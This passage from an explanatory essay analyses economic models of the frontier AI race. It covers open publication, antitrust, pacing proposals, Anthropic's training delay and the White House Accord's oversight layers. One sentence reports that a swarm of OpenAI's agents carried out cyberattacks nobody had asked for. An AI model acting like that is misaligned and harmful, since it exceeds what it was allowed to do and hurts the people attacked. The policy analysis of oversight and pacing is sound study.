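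**Open publication.** Gan considers an ideal case in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all advance along one shared frontier. No company can improve its chance of winning by doing more research, since its rivals benefit just as much.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. When three companies work separately, one that speeds up brings only its own arrival forward and counts only a third of the hazard it adds. When they share a frontier, its research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much and adds a third as much hazard. Each company then weighs the full danger of a faster frontier against the full benefit, as the three would if they set a common rule. The companies therefore slow to an average research share of 0.06 percent, compared with 0.33 percent if the contest disappeared but they still worked separately.

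In practice, publication would fall well short of this. At the level of competition in Gan's scenario, a company that waited three months to publish would still have about 25 percent better odds against each rival. Companies could also keep their best research private, and foreign competitors would read whatever they published. Another reason for caution is that Choi and colleagues find a race to the bottom more likely when firms' technologies are more alike.

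### Antitrust and the protection of incumbents

Companies that agree to slow down together may run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Gan suggests separating standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Under US Justice Department guidance, qualifying joint ventures and work on standards already fall under a "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition instead of prohibiting them outright. But slower research also affects customers by freeing computing power to serve them today and delaying better models. Gan's model has no prices or customer demand, so it can't show that an antitrust exemption would leave customers better off.

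A related objection is that a speed limit protects whoever is already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace.

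The models support part of this objection. If every company slows equally, their relative positions stay the same, so a limit is worth more to the leader than to a company hoping to overtake it. But a rule that benefits one company can also benefit the others. Bueno de Mesquita tells UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company's interest in the rule it proposes doesn't settle whether the rule would make the race safer.

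A limit can be designed to weaken the objection. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy restrains the firm at the capability frontier and lets the follower catch up. Such a rule would protect the industry from the most advanced systems without preserving the leader's advantage. It would be less suitable if every company's system carried its own danger, because followers would then add risk as they caught up.

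### The proposals and agreements of 2026

In their July letter, employees of the leading companies asked for the means to slow the whole field, without specifying a pace. In the models' terms, they wanted to make a common rule possible.

Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access. Second, companies in democratic countries would adopt a common rule by agreeing on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down.

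Amodei's two reasons for acting then were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research. In Gan's scenario, the best common rule with at most a year's delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, which is a large reduction but leaves most of the risk.

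In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI with little human involvement), and pacing of the frontier. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants pacing.

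This time Anthropic also slowed down on its own. The delay to its training made the headline of the report by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, gives the details:

- Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.
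- It is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A fixed wait slows a fast developer more than a slow one, which makes it useful as a speed limit. Suppose a company starts using a new model to develop its successor every six months. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 8 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 33 to 49 percent. If the cycle shrank to two months, the same waits would lengthen it by up to 23 percent and roughly 100 to 150 percent. The actual effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

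The six-week delay is a small test of unilateral restraint. If one of the three companies in Gan's main scenario arrived six weeks later and the others did not respond, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 74 percent, and that company's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to 31 percent. Anthropic's investors did not seem alarmed by the news. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a delay of a year.

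On September 29, the president and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia) signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The Accord could make the race safer if the audits led companies to do more safety research, but the companies in the model respond to greater safety by speeding up.

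| Computing power for safety research | Research share of racing companies | Probability of catastrophe, racing | Probability under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Multiplying safety research by five would therefore achieve less than a third of what a common rule on speed could achieve with no extra research. Turning the Accord into law would make its audits compulsory but would not change this comparison.

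The companies in Gan's model can't respond to what auditors discover about their rivals, so the model leaves out one way the Accord might help. Regular audits could reveal that a company had sped up, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But audits could support a threat of retaliation only if rivals learned the results, and the Accord doesn't require companies to publish them.
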